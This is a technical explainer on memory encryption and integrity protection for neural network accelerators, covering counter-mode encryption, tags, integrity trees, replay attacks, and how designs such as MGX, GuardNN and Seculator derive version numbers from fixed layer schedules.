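# Memory Encryption and Integrity Protection Built on the Predictable Schedules of Neural Network Accelerators

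## What memory encryption must do for a neural network accelerator

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a block inside a larger chip, built to run neural networks. Many papers call it a neural processing unit, or NPU. It has little memory of its own, so it keeps the network and most intermediate results in separate DRAM chips. Anyone who can reach those chips, or the wires leading to them, can copy a trained model or a user's private input, or change the data and so change the result. Memory encryption makes the copies useless, and integrity protection detects the changes. Processor makers already had methods for both, but those methods add a lot of memory traffic. From 2020 onward, several research groups proposed methods for accelerators with less overhead. Their designs, including MGX, GuardNN, TNPU and SecureLoop, rely on the fact that an accelerator reads and writes its memory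 in an order fixed before the run.

### Layers, tiles and on-chip buffers

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer combines an array of numbers (its input features) with an array of learned numbers (the weights) to produce output features, which become the next layer's input. These arrays are called tensors. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the features form a stack of two-dimensional maps called channels. Small filters made of weights slide across the maps, and each output value is a sum of products over the filter window and all input channels.

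Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) describe inference as a simple loop in *MgX*, the preprint that introduced the MGX design. For each layer, the accelerator fetches input features and weights from DRAM, computes, and writes the output features back to DRAM.

The arrays are far too big to fetch all at once. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) simulates an accelerator with a 32-by-32 grid of arithmetic units and a 240 KB on-chip buffer. One of its test networks, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million weights. Even at one byte each, the weights would take up more than 500 times the buffer's capacity.

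The accelerator works on one piece of data, or tile, at a time. *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds its design around three operations: a move-in copies a tile from DRAM to the on-chip buffer, a compute step processes it, and a move-out writes the result back. While the arithmetic units process one tile, the next is already loading, which is called double buffering. Software sets the whole schedule in advance. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes this schedule as nested loops that fix the tile sizes and the order of the work.

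Sometimes an output tile has to leave the chip before it is finished. Shrivastava and Sarangi give a small example with two input channels, three output maps, and room on the chip for only one output tile. The accelerator loads a tile of the first input channel, computes its contribution to each of the three output tiles in turn, and writes each unfinished tile to DRAM. Then it loads the second channel's tile, reads each output tile back, adds to it, and writes it out again. The unfinished values are called partial sums. Because of them, the same address holds two different values within a single layer, which complicates security.

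### The threat model

The main designs put the trust boundary at the edge of the chip. They assume that an attacker cannot observe or change anything inside the chip, but can read, alter or roll back data in off-chip memory or on the bus, either with physical tools or through a compromised operating system. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) still uses almost the same model.

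The designs differ in whether they trust the host processor that sends the accelerator its commands. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) trusts only the accelerator and treats the host as hostile. *TNPU* places the processor and the NPU on one trusted chip, and also trusts the application code that runs there in an enclave, a protected environment.

Memory encryption must keep a network's inputs, outputs, weights and intermediate results secret. It usually does not have to hide the network's structure, which the MGX and GuardNN papers both treat as public. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses, and researchers have inferred a network's layers from the pattern of accesses. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016), the main account of the hardware behind Intel's SGX enclaves, similarly allows the attacker to learn when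 the processor writes and to which addresses. The accelerator papers also do not defend against power and electromagnetic measurements, or against attacks on the model itself, such as doctored input images. TNPU cannot guarantee service either, since an untrusted operating system still schedules the NPU.

*SILK* (2026) explains why checking the model only once, when it is loaded, is not enough. An accelerator running a large language model repeatedly moves weights, activations and the key-value cache (stored results for earlier tokens) through memory, and an attacker can alter data after the check but before it is used.

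Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK* (2026), surveyed 51 designs for trusted execution on accelerators and found that many had no memory encryption, which leaves them open to physical attack. Published accounts conflict on whether NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs encrypt their memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says the Hopper and Blackwell generations restrict who may read GPU memory but keep the weights there in plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists GPU memory among the places where data stay encrypted and integrity-protected. *CloakLM* is more specific and gives a reason, the overhead of decrypting on every access, while the benchmarking paper makes its claim in passing. A reviewer would do well to check with the vendor.

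### Encryption and tags

Most of these designs encrypt in counter mode, although some, TNPU among them, chose another cipher mode. Let P be the data, a the address, v the version number and K a secret key. The ciphertext C is

C = P ⊕ AES_K(a ‖ v)

where ‖ joins two bit strings, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and AES is the standard block cipher, which turns 128 bits into another 128 bits under a key. The cipher never touches the data. It scrambles the address and version number into a pad, and the chip XORs the pad with the data. XORing with the same pad again decrypts. The attraction is speed, since the chip can compute the pad while the data are still on their way from DRAM.

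Intel's engine, as Gueron describes it, protects memory in 64-byte lines, each of which needs four 128-bit pads. The cipher input for each pad contains a 34-bit line address, two bits that identify which quarter of the line the pad covers, and a 56-bit version number.

The encryption is secure only if the chip never uses a pad twice. If it encrypts P₁ and P₂ with the same pad, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get P₁ ⊕ P₂. Pads differ between locations because the addresses differ, and between writes to the same location because the version number changes. Two addresses can therefore share a version number, but a single address must never repeat one under the same key.

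Encryption alone does not reveal tampering. An attacker who flips a bit of C flips the same bit of P. So the chip also computes an authentication tag T with a second secret key L:

T = H_L(C, a ‖ v)

H is a keyed checksum. The chip stores the tag T in DRAM, recomputes it on every read and compares the two values. Altered ciphertext causes a mismatch, and so does a valid block moved to a different address, because the address is part of the calculation. With the 56-bit tags of Intel's engine, a random guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of succeeding. A wrong guess locks the memory controller until the machine restarts with new keys.

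The formula likewise includes the version number to catch old data. This works only if the chip uses the right version number when it checks. A general-purpose processor has too many memory blocks to keep all their version numbers on the chip, so it stores them in DRAM, where the attacker can also reach them.

### A replay attack on one block

Suppose a partial sum sits at address a and, for simplicity, fills a block by itself. After the first input channel, the sum is 5. The chip writes it with version number 1, so memory holds the ciphertext C₁, the version number 1 and the tag T₁ = H_L(C₁, a ‖ 1). The attacker copies all three.

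The second channel adds 6, so the chip writes 11 with version number 2. Memory now holds C₂, the number 2 and T₂. The attacker copies these too, then puts the first set back.

When the chip needs the sum again, it reads version number 1 from memory and computes H_L(C₁, a ‖ 1), which equals T₁. The check passes even though the attacker has broken no key and forged no tag, and the block decrypts to 5. The third channel adds 4, so the chip gets 9 instead of the correct answer, 15.

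The attack also breaks secrecy. To write the 9 back, the chip adds one to the stored version number, gets 2, and encrypts with the pad for address a and version 2, which it already used to encrypt the 11. The attacker kept C₂ and can XOR it with the new ciphertext to get 11 ⊕ 9, which in binary is 1011 ⊕ 1001 = 0010. The attacker now knows exactly which bits differ between the two secret values.

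If the chip had taken the version number 2 from somewhere the attacker could not reach, it would have computed H_L(C₁, a ‖ 2), which matches T₁ only with negligible probability. The tag formula was adequate, but the chip had no trusted version number. Without one, a tag cannot show freshness, the property that a read returns the latest value written.

*SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) states that a replay, which puts back an earlier pair of data and tag at the same address, passes verification. The paper describes attackers doing this by inserting a device on the memory bus, supplying a malicious memory module, or unplugging a module and reconnecting it later with its old contents. Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory rows, is poorly suited to replay because demonstrated attacks flip fewer than ten bits in a line, while a replay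 has to restore the old data and tag exactly. Replay therefore mostly requires physical access, which is a fair assumption for a device in a customer's hands or a server in somebody else's building.

### The integrity tree

The processor protects the stored version numbers with further checks and keeps only the final counter on the chip. Gueron explains this with a small tree. Four data blocks, D₀ to D₃, each have a tag and a version number. The four version numbers, n₀ to n₃, sit together in one line of memory. That line has its own tag, computed over the four numbers and one more counter, r, and only r stays on the chip.

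To read D₀, the chip works downward from what it can trust:

1. It fetches D₀ with its tag, and the line of version numbers with its tag.
2. It checks the line's tag using r. If this passes, n₀ is current.
3. It checks the tag of D₀ using n₀, and only then lets the data through.

An attacker can restore an old D₀, its old tag and the old n₀, but then the line of version numbers no longer matches its tag. Restoring the line's old tag as well does not help, because the chip computed that tag with an earlier value of r.

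Writing takes more work. To write D₂, the chip first verifies the existing contents, then increments both n₂ and r and recomputes two tags. The scheme fails without the initial check, because an attacker could roll back n₃ just before the write. The chip would then compute a new, valid tag over a line containing the stale number, and an old copy of D₃ would pass verification.

A bigger memory needs a tree with more levels, and the hardware checks each line of counters against a counter in the line above. The older Merkle tree stores hashes instead of counters and tags. In Intel's engine, a 64-byte line holds eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit tag, and the top of the tree fits in 4 KB on the chip.

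Version numbers alone add 10.9% to storage, since every 64 bytes of data needs a 56-bit (7-byte) number. The MGX paper rounds this to 11% and counts it against bandwidth as well, because the numbers have to travel over the bus. VGG16, at one byte per weight, needs about 15 MB of version numbers, about 60 times the size of the whole on-chip buffer in the Seculator simulation. Data tags and the upper levels of the integrity tree take up additional space. In the configuration Gueron reports, a reserved region of 128 MB leaves 96 MB for the user's data.

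Traffic can grow by much more than storage. A full check of one line in this engine takes six DRAM reads: the data, its tag, its version number and three levels of the tree.

### Counter caches and streaming tensors

To avoid six reads for every one, processors keep recently used version numbers and tree counters in a small on-chip store called the counter cache. The chip checked each cached number when loading it, and the number has not left the chip since, so the climb up the tree can stop there. If the version number is in the cache, Intel's engine needs two DRAM reads, one for the data and one for the tag. If it is missing, the chip fetches it and climbs the tree until it reaches a cached counter or the root. The chip cannot start computing the pad without the version number, so decryption has to wait and counter mode loses its speed advantage.

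A cache helps when a program soon returns to the same data (temporal locality). It also helps when a program uses neighbouring data (spatial locality), because one line of counters serves several adjacent blocks. Tensor accesses have plenty of spatial locality but very little temporal locality, because the accelerator streams through megabytes of features in order and may not return to the beginning until the next layer.

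A 4 KB counter cache has 64 lines. With Intel's eight counters per line, it covers 64 × 8 blocks of 64 bytes, or 32 KB of data. Later designs fit more counters in a line by splitting each one into a long part shared by a group of blocks and a short part for each block. With 64 counters per line, the same cache covers 256 KB. A tensor of a few megabytes is much larger than that, so the cache evicts the tensor's early counters long before they are needed again. Hua and colleagues tried larger caches in the MGX experiments and found that the gains soon diminished. They concluded that a streaming workload benefits little unless the cache can hold counters from one layer to the next.

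Memory protection can slow an NPU even when its counter cache seldom misses, because each miss can require checking successive levels of the integrity tree. Lee and colleagues simulated 14 workloads on NPUs with 64 counters per line, and the counter cache seldom missed in 12 of them. Protection still lengthened run time by 21% on average for the smaller NPU.

Cached tags have a lower hit rate than cached counters because each line covers fewer values. Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that one line of split counters covers 1,024 four-byte values, while one line of 8-byte tags covers 128. However, a tag miss requires only one extra read and no tree traversal.

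To protect up to 512 GB, Intel's later server version of SGX drops the counters and the integrity tree, and with them the hardware guarantee of integrity and freshness. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues found in 2022 that commercial products which encrypted all of memory either had no replay protection or confined it to a small region. A designer who uses the processor's method in an accelerator faces the same choice between covering all of memory and preventing replay, and the accelerator's workloads are also poorly suited to the counter cache.

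### Writes that can be worked out in advance

A processor stores version numbers because it has no other way to recover them. Which blocks a program writes, and how often, can depend on the program's data, and when the cache writes a block to DRAM depends on what else it holds.

An accelerator has far less freedom, because its software or control unit orders every transfer explicitly, in large pieces, following loops set before the run. GuardNN (Hua and colleagues) points out that an accelerator typically reads and writes all the output features of a layer the same number of times. The accelerator can usually work out how many times it has written a given tile from the current layer and loop position, which are already on the chip, and a count of the inputs processed so far. The later SecureLoop takes this as a starting assumption, and *S2Loop* (Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also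 assumes that an accelerator can easily calculate both addresses and version numbers on the chip.

In the replay example, the chip has added two channels to the sum, so it knows the version number must be 2 regardless of what memory holds, and the old block fails its check. If the chip can do this for every tile, it doesn't need to keep version numbers in DRAM, so it needs neither a tree to protect them nor a cache to speed up the tree. Only the data and their tags stay off the chip. An accelerator running a fixed schedule can largely predict its writes, which a processor cannot do, but some networks decide at run time which values to compute or store, so the prediction is not complete.

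## Deriving version numbers from the layer schedule

In 2020, the MGX preprint by Hua and colleagues presented an algorithm that uses the predictability of an accelerator's writes to generate version numbers. MGX uses the same counter-mode encryption and the same kind of tag as a processor. But a processor fetches the version number from memory and then has to check that it is current, whereas an MGX accelerator computes it from a few values that never leave the chip.

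The accelerator also needs far fewer version numbers. MGX assigns one to a whole object, such as a layer's weights or its output features, whereas Intel's engine assigns one to every 64 bytes. The blocks of an object can share a version number because their addresses differ.

### Two requirements and two functions

Any rule that generates version numbers has to meet two requirements:

- Uniqueness, which the preprint calls the security requirement. Under one key, every write to a given address must have a different version number.
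- Correctness. A read must use the version number of the most recent write to that address.

A correctness failure is less serious than a uniqueness failure. If the chip reads a block with the wrong version number, it computes the wrong pad and decrypts the block to noise. The tag check then fails and the run stops, but no secret leaks. GuardNN relies on this when it lets an untrusted host supply the version numbers for reading features. A uniqueness failure makes the chip use a pad twice and lets an old block pass as a new one, so a reviewer should first check the version numbers used for writes.

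In MGX a function called getVN computes the number for each read or write:

v = getVN(S_MGX, S_acc, ID)

S_MGX is a small set of counters that the chip keeps for this purpose. S_acc is state that the accelerator's control unit already holds, such as the current layer. ID identifies the object. A second function, updateS(S_MGX, S_acc), advances the counters. The chip calls getVN on every transfer but updateS only occasionally, such as when a new input arrives.

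These requirements barely restrict reads. The accelerator may read an object in any order and any number of times, because reading does not change a version number. This matters for convolution, where a filter at the edge of one tile also needs values from the next tile, so the accelerator reads the border values more than once.

Writes are more restricted because each address may receive only one write per version number, though writes can come in any order. The accelerator can also skip a write, as long as nothing reads that location later.

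Under the one-write rule, a cipher block must not span two output tiles that the accelerator writes separately, because the accelerator would write that block twice under the same version number. For example, suppose the cipher works on 16-byte blocks, each row of a tile holds 20 one-byte values, and the next tile's row follows directly in memory. The second block then holds the last four bytes of the first tile's row and the first twelve of the next tile's. A designer can avoid this by padding each row to 32 bytes or by choosing tile widths that are multiples of the block size.

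### The registers for weights and features

For neural networks, S_MGX consists of two registers. CTR_W goes up by one whenever the weights change, which during inference means whenever the user loads a new model. CTR_I goes up by one for each new input. The rules are then

weights: v = CTR_W

features: v = CTR_I ‖ id

where id is a fixed positive integer that identifies the layer. The weights can keep a single number throughout inference because the accelerator only reads them. Features need both parts. The accelerator reuses the same buffers for different layers, so the layer identifier has to change, and it runs the same layers again for the next input, so the input count has to change too.

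Take a network with three layers. Its features alternate between two buffers in DRAM, one starting at address 4096 and the other at 8192, while the weights sit at 32768 and above. The version number has 64 bits, of which the last 8 hold the identifier, so v = 256 × CTR_I + id. Following the preprint's pseudo-code, the network's input has identifier 1 and the output of layer l has identifier l + 1. Both registers start at zero. The chip makes these writes for one model and two inputs:

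| Write | Start address | CTR_I | id | Version number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of all layers | 32768 | – | – | 1 |
| First input | 4096 | 1 | 1 | 257 |
| Layer 1 output | 8192 | 1 | 2 | 258 |
| Layer 2 output | 4096 | 1 | 3 | 259 |
| Layer 3 output | 8192 | 1 | 4 | 260 |
| Second input | 4096 | 2 | 1 | 513 |
| Layer 1 output | 8192 | 2 | 2 | 514 |
| Layer 2 output | 4096 | 2 | 3 | 515 |
| Layer 3 output | 8192 | 2 | 4 | 516 |

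The buffer at 4096 receives version numbers 257, 259, 513 and 515, and the buffer at 8192 receives 258, 260, 514 and 516. Neither list contains a repeat. The chip applies the same rule to reads. When layer 2 of the second input reads address 8192 using version number 514, the chip derives that number from the current input, 2, and the layer that produced the data, layer 1.

An attacker might save the contents of the buffer at address 4096, including the tags, after layer 2 processes the first input, then restore them at the same point in the second run. The saved tags were computed with version 259, but layer 3 checks them with version 515, so the check fails. If the version number were only the layer identifier, it would be 3 in both runs and the old features would pass. If it were only CTR_I, the first input and the output of layer 2 would both be written to address 4096 under version 1.

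This requires little hardware. The chip needs the two registers and takes the identifier from the control unit, which already tracks the layer.

GuardNN, from the same group, builds the version number slightly differently, using two registers. One counts inputs. The other resets to zero when a new input arrives and increments with each compute instruction that writes features, so nobody has to assign identifiers in advance. For a plain chain of layers, the resulting sequence is much the same as in the table.

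### Bypass connections and partial sums

In some networks, such as the image classifiers ResNet and DenseNet, a layer's output skips ahead and also feeds a later layer. Suppose layer 3 of the example adds the output of layer 1 to the output of layer 2. Layer 1's output now has to survive until layer 3 has read it, so layer 3 cannot overwrite address 8192 and writes to a third buffer at 12288 instead. For the first input:

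1. Layer 1 writes 8192 under 258.
2. Layer 2 reads 8192 under 258 and writes 4096 under 259.
3. Layer 3 reads 4096 under 259 and 8192 under 258, then writes 12288 under 260.

The version numbers for writes stay the same, but those for reads are harder to determine because a layer's input may not come from the layer just before it. MGX represents the network as a graph in which each layer is a node and each feature tensor is an edge from the layer that wrote it to the layers that read it. Each edge has a version number. The chip can use this graph to find the layer that produced each input, however far back it is.

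When a layer accumulates partial sums and writes its output to DRAM k times before finishing, MGX gives that layer k identifiers. If layer 2 of the plain three-layer chain takes its input channels in two groups, it writes every output tile once after each group. The identifiers are then 1 for the input, 2 for layer 1, 3 and 4 for the two passes of layer 2, and 5 for layer 3. For the first input, the chip writes to the buffer at 4096 under version numbers 257 (the input), 259 (unfinished sums) and 260 (finished sums). During the second pass, it reads each sum under 259, adds to it and writes the result under 260. Layer 3 then reads the finished sums under 260. If an attacker restores the unfinished sums before layer 3 starts, the check fails because their tags were computed for 259.

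Recurrent networks feed a layer's output back into the same layer at the next time step, so their graph contains a loop. Hua and colleagues unroll the loop and treat each time step as a separate layer. The method then works as before but needs more identifiers. Ten layers unrolled over 500 steps need 5,000, so each identifier takes 13 bits.

### How long the numbers last

The chip has to change its key before a version number repeats. If version numbers are 64 bits long and the identifier takes 8, 56 bits remain for CTR_I. That allows 2⁵⁶ inputs, about 72 quadrillion. At a million inputs per second, the counter would last about 2,300 years.

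The preprint sets aside 8 bits for the identifier in networks with fewer than 256 layers whose features go to memory once per layer. A layer that processes 512 input channels one at a time, writing partial sums to DRAM after each, needs 512 identifiers by itself. In an 8-bit field, identifier 257 wraps around to 1. If the hardware adds the fields instead of joining them, identifier 257 for the first input gives 256 + 257 = 513, which is also the second input's version number for identifier 1. Either error can repeat a version number at the same address.

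The designer should set the width of the field from the total number of feature writes in the schedule, counting every pass. A 16-bit field provides 65,535 identifiers and leaves room for 2⁴⁸ inputs, which would last about nine years at a million per second. Few sessions will come near that, so the designer can choose a generous width.

### Version numbers during training

Training runs the network forward, as inference does, and compares the result with the right answer. It then works backward through the layers, computing gradients for each one. The gradients show how a change in the features or weights would change the error, and training uses them to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the features of every layer, so the accelerator keeps them all in memory instead of alternating between two buffers.

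In training, CTR_I counts iterations. Each feature tensor has a gradient tensor of the same shape, and MGX gives both the same version number. This is safe because the gradients have their own addresses. Suppose the three-layer network is in its seventh iteration, so that 256 × 7 = 1792 and the forward pass has written its features under 1793 to 1796. The weights have had one load and six updates, so CTR_W is 7. After computing the error, the chip writes the gradient of the final output under 1796. The backward pass continues as follows:

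| Layer | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gradient of its output (1796), its weights (7), layer 2 features (1795) | Gradient of layer 2 features (1795), new weights (8) |
| 2 | Gradient of its output (1795), its weights (7), layer 1 features (1794) | Gradient of layer 1 features (1794), new weights (8) |
| 1 | Gradient of its output (1794), its weights (7), network input (1793) | New weights (8) |

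Partway through an iteration, some layers' weights are stored under version 8 and others are still under version 7. The chip has to read weights under CTR_W and write them under CTR_W + 1, and it can advance the register only after writing the last layer. One register is enough for all the weights because every layer's weights change once per iteration. If the user freezes some layers, the frozen weights need their own register, or the chip has to rewrite them along with the others.

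Sharing version numbers between features and gradients also depends on how often the accelerator writes the gradients. Hua and colleagues observe that it usually writes them once, but a bypass connection can add a second write. In the earlier example, layers 2 and 3 both read the output of layer 1, so the gradient of that output is the sum of two contributions that arrive at different times. If the accelerator stores the first contribution in DRAM and later adds the second, it writes the gradient twice but the features only once. The rule for partial sums handles this case by giving the gradient two identifiers.

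### Seculator's write patterns

With many passes per layer, something has to tell the chip which pass it is on for every tile. Seculator, the 2022 design by Shrivastava and Sarangi, does this with a small circuit. They listed the version numbers that an accelerator would write under common loop orders and found that one formula covered all of them:

(1^η, 2^η … κ^η)^ρ

The exponents mean repetition, so 1³ stands for 1, 1, 1. η is the number of consecutive tile writes that share a version number, κ is the number of times each tile is written to memory before it is finished, and ρ is the number of times the whole staircase repeats.

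The simplest case is the earlier example with two input channels, three output maps and room for one output tile. The chip writes the three unfinished tiles under version 1 after the first channel, then writes the same three under version 2 after the second. The version sequence is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, or 1³ 2³, with η = 3, κ = 2 and ρ = 1. Between the two rounds, the chip reads back 1, 1, 1. It does not read the finished tiles until the next layer, so the read pattern within a layer is the write pattern without its last step.

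If t counts the layer's tile writes from zero, the formula amounts to

v = 1 + (⌊t / η⌋ mod κ)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For t = 4 in the example, 4/3 rounds down to 1, and v = 2. Hardware does not even need the division, since three nested counters generate the same sequence.

Real feature maps are larger than one tile. If the maps in the example cover four tile positions each, the pattern depends on the order of the loops:

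| Loops, outermost first | η, κ, ρ | Version numbers written | Tile writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, input channel, output map | 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, four times over | 24 |
| Input channel, position, output map | 12, 2, 1 | Twelve 1s, then twelve 2s | 24 |
| Position, output map, input channel | 12, 1, 1 | Twelve 1s | 12 |

The last order finishes each output tile on the chip before writing it, so there are no partial sums in memory. In the first order, the version number returns to 1 after every six writes, when the chip moves to a new tile position. This is allowed because version numbers only have to differ between writes to the same address.

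Shrivastava and Sarangi apply the same formula to matrix multiplication, the main operation in transformers. Suppose the accelerator computes R = P × Q by holding a tile of P and multiplying it by each matching tile of Q. If R has two rows and two columns of tiles, and each tile is the sum of three products, the writes to the first row of R have version numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the writes to the second row repeat that sequence.

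A designer has to match the pattern to the actual loop order, and a table in the preprint shows how easily this can go wrong. For the case where the accelerator holds tiles of Q, the table lists the steps of the sum as the outermost loop, then the columns of R, then the rows, but the pattern beside it fits loops with columns outermost. With two rows, two columns and two sum steps, the printed pattern is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. The listed loops write all four output tiles in the first step and the same four in the second, so each tile in the first column would get version 1 both times, and each tile in the second column would get version 2 both times. The correct pattern for those loops is 1⁴ 2⁴. This is probably a slip in the table, but hardware configured from it would break the uniqueness requirement. A reviewer can catch such errors by following one address through the loops and checking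 that its version numbers run 1, 2, up to κ.

Seculator's generator restarts at 1 in every layer, so the cipher input also includes the layer number, the feature map's number and the block's position within the map to tell layers apart. The input does not distinguish one run from the next, so the chip makes a new key for each run by joining its secret identifier to a fresh random number. Changing the key makes weights left in DRAM under the old key unreadable, so the chip must load them again or protect them with a separate key. MGX can keep its key and advance CTR_I instead.

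The host sends η, κ and ρ over a secure channel, so the uniqueness of the version numbers depends partly on the host. Shrivastava and Sarangi synthesised the circuit in a 28 nm process, scaled the results to 8 nm, and reported an area of 40 μm², about 1% of the 3,900 μm² for AES.

### Why the tree becomes unnecessary

The chip stores no version numbers in DRAM, so it doesn't need a tree to protect them. The remaining step is to show that tags alone now guarantee freshness.

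Suppose the chip is about to read address a and has computed version number v. By the correctness requirement, v is the number of the latest write to a. By the uniqueness requirement, the chip has made only one write with the pair (a, v) under the current keys, so it has produced only one tag for that pair. An attacker who wants the chip to accept anything else has these options:

- Put back older data from address a. The chip computed that tag with an earlier version number.
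- Move data from another address. The chip computed that tag with the other address, even if the version number is the same.
- Alter the data or invent new data. The chip has never computed a tag for it with a and v.

In every case the attacker must forge the keyed checksum for a combination of data, address and version number that the chip never tagged, which is as hard as it was before. Hua and colleagues argue along these lines that MGX's integrity protection is as strong as its checksum function and its encryption as strong as standard counter mode.

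Each step of the argument relies on one of the requirements, so the argument holds only while the chip's counters are correct. Resets and reused buffers need checking because they can repeat an earlier pair of address and version number.

### Memory checking and time labels

Theoretical computer scientists had studied a more general version of this problem. A memory checker stands between a user with a little trusted storage and a large memory that an adversary controls. *MacORAMa* (Mathialagan and Vafa, 2023) defines a memory checker as one that returns the right value or aborts, whatever the adversary does, and never aborts if the memory works correctly. An integrity tree is a memory checker. For a memory of N words and a fixed number of trusted words, the best known constructions need about log N accesses per user request, since the checker has to follow a path through the tree.

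For a long time nobody knew whether a better scheme could avoid logarithmic overhead. A 2009 result gave a lower bound of order log N / log log N, but only for checkers whose accesses are deterministic and do not depend on what earlier accesses returned. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, 2025) proved the first tight lower bound for general memory checkers. The bound covers schemes with computational security, which rests on ciphers and keyed checksums, so better cryptography will not remove the overhead. Replay protection for all of a large memory, with little trusted storage, therefore requires an overhead that grows with the memory.

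For each read, MGX fetches the data and one tag, however large the memory is, and it keeps two registers on the chip. This seems to beat the bound only because the bound applies to a different problem. As Boyle and colleagues describe it, a memory checker lets the user issue instructions and must answer correctly after each one, for any sequence of reads and writes, including unpredictable ones. MGX still assumes a small trusted store, but its known schedule means it doesn't have to handle arbitrary sequences.

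Suppose a program may write each of a million memory blocks at most once, in any order. There are 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of version numbers, so recording the current one takes a million bits. If the program always writes the blocks in the same order, only 1,000,001 combinations can occur, one for each point in the run, and a 20-bit step counter identifies the current one. The chip can store so little because its position in the schedule determines every version number. Boyle and colleagues prove their bound with a different argument.

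The idea of computing write counts from the position in a run is much older than MGX. It appears in Goldreich and Ostrovsky's *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (1995), which combined conference papers from 1987 and 1990. To stop an observer from learning about a program through the addresses it accesses, they introduced oblivious RAM, which replaces the program's accesses with a longer sequence that looks the same for any two inputs with the same running time.

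Goldreich and Ostrovsky also considered an adversary who changes the memory, and introduced time-labelled simulation to defend against one. A simulation is time-labelled if the processor can compute, from the current step j and an address a, how many times it has already written to a. This count is Q(j, a). The processor includes the count in each tag and recomputes it when reading, so an old value fails the check. Q serves the same purpose as getVN. In MGX, the input count and the layer identifier take the place of j.

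Oblivious RAM has to impose predictability on an arbitrary program, which slows the program down. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's construction slows it by a polylogarithmic factor, and they showed that at least a logarithmic slowdown is unavoidable. An accelerator running a fixed network already makes the same accesses for every input, so its write counts are predictable without any slowdown.

MGX needs only the writes to be predictable, not the whole schedule. Hua and colleagues illustrate this with an H.264 video decoder, which builds many frames from parts of other frames, so its reads are irregular and depend on the video. But it writes each address in the output buffer only once per frame, so the version number is a count of the videos loaded so far, joined to the frame number.

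Frame numbers follow display order, which can differ from decoding order. When a frame is predicted from both its neighbours, the decoder processes them first, although one of them is displayed later. To decode frame F, it reads the neighbours using frame numbers F − 1 and F + 1. It can safely write frame 3 before frame 2, because the numbers must be unique but need not increase. The group added MGX encryption to an open-source decoder and confirmed in a hardware simulation that the encryption worked and that no address was written twice within a frame.

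An accelerator can also derive version numbers from the layer schedule when a neural network skips some computations at run time, provided that the skipped writes do not make the count wrong. If the number of writes to an address depends on the data, the accelerator's position in the schedule no longer determines the version number. The accelerator then has to store a count for that part of memory, either on the chip or, if there is no room, in DRAM with an integrity tree to protect it.

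## Deciding who keeps the version numbers

An accelerator can calculate a version number only if something tracks its position in the schedule. In MGX, registers and the control unit on the chip do this. In most systems, though, software on a host processor sets the schedule and issues the commands. That software could keep the version numbers too, which would simplify the hardware. But the user would then have to trust the software, because it could break the encryption by reusing a version number for a write.

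Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 42 rely on a processor's trusted execution environment, the hardware that runs enclaves. They also found that most designs make the user trust a substantial amount of hardware and software. They identify this and poor compatibility between platforms as the two main obstacles to wider use.

### GuardNN's instructions

GuardNN does not need a trusted processor. The software that compiles and schedules neural networks is large and complex, but an accelerator has few instructions (about a dozen in Google's first TPU). Hua and colleagues therefore leave all the software on the untrusted host and limit what the instructions can do, so that none of them can output a secret in plaintext.

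The user has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, which builds a different private key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. The prototype has 21,800 lines of code: 9,000 for the original accelerator, 8,300 for the protection and 4,500 for firmware on a small microcontroller.

A session uses these instructions:

1. GetPK returns the chip's public key and certificate, so the user can check that the chip is genuine.
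2. InitSession runs a key exchange that gives the chip and the user a session key unknown to the host. The chip also erases everything from earlier sessions, picks a new memory key and sets its counters to zero. The user decides at this point whether to turn on integrity protection.
3. SetWeight imports the user's weights. The chip decrypts them with the session key, encrypts them again with the memory key, writes them to DRAM and adds one to its weight counter.
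4. SetInput does the same for an input. It adds one to the input counter and resets the feature counter to zero.
5. SetReadCTR lets the host tell the chip which number to use when it reads features from a given range of addresses.
6. Forward runs a computation, such as a layer, and writes the output features. The chip then adds one to the feature counter.
7. ExportOutput decrypts the result inside the chip and encrypts it with the session key for the user.
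8. SignOutput signs hashes of the input, the weights, the output and the sequence of instructions with their operands.

The host repeats SetReadCTR and Forward for each layer. For the first input to a three-layer network, the input counter is 1 and the chip writes the three layers' outputs under feature counts 0, 1 and 2. The host sets the read number to 0 before layer 2 and to 1 before layer 3. If a bypass connection also takes layer 1's output to layer 3, the host sets the number to 0 for the range of addresses holding that output. The host can work out these numbers because it planned the schedule, so the chip doesn't need a graph of the network.

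### Why a wrong read number reveals nothing

Suppose the chip has encrypted layer 1's output P at address a under feature count 0, and a hostile host sets the read number to 7. Leaving out the input counter, which is the same for both, the chip computes

C ⊕ pad(a, 7) = P ⊕ pad(a, 0) ⊕ pad(a, 7)

The two pads do not cancel, so the result is noise. The chip runs layer 2 on the noise and writes the output under the next feature count, with a pad it has never used. The host gets only more ciphertext. If the host calls ExportOutput, the user receives an encrypted but useless result.

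GuardNN keeps the counters for write version numbers on the chip, because a host that could choose these numbers could make the chip reuse an encryption pad. The counters advance regardless of what the host does. The host can call InitSession with its own public key, but the chip then erases its state and changes the memory key, so the host gets an empty session.

The chip's timing must not leak information either. Hua and colleagues require that each instruction's duration and memory access pattern not depend on the data. Most accelerators meet this requirement, but those that skip work depending on data values do not.

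### Confidentiality without integrity

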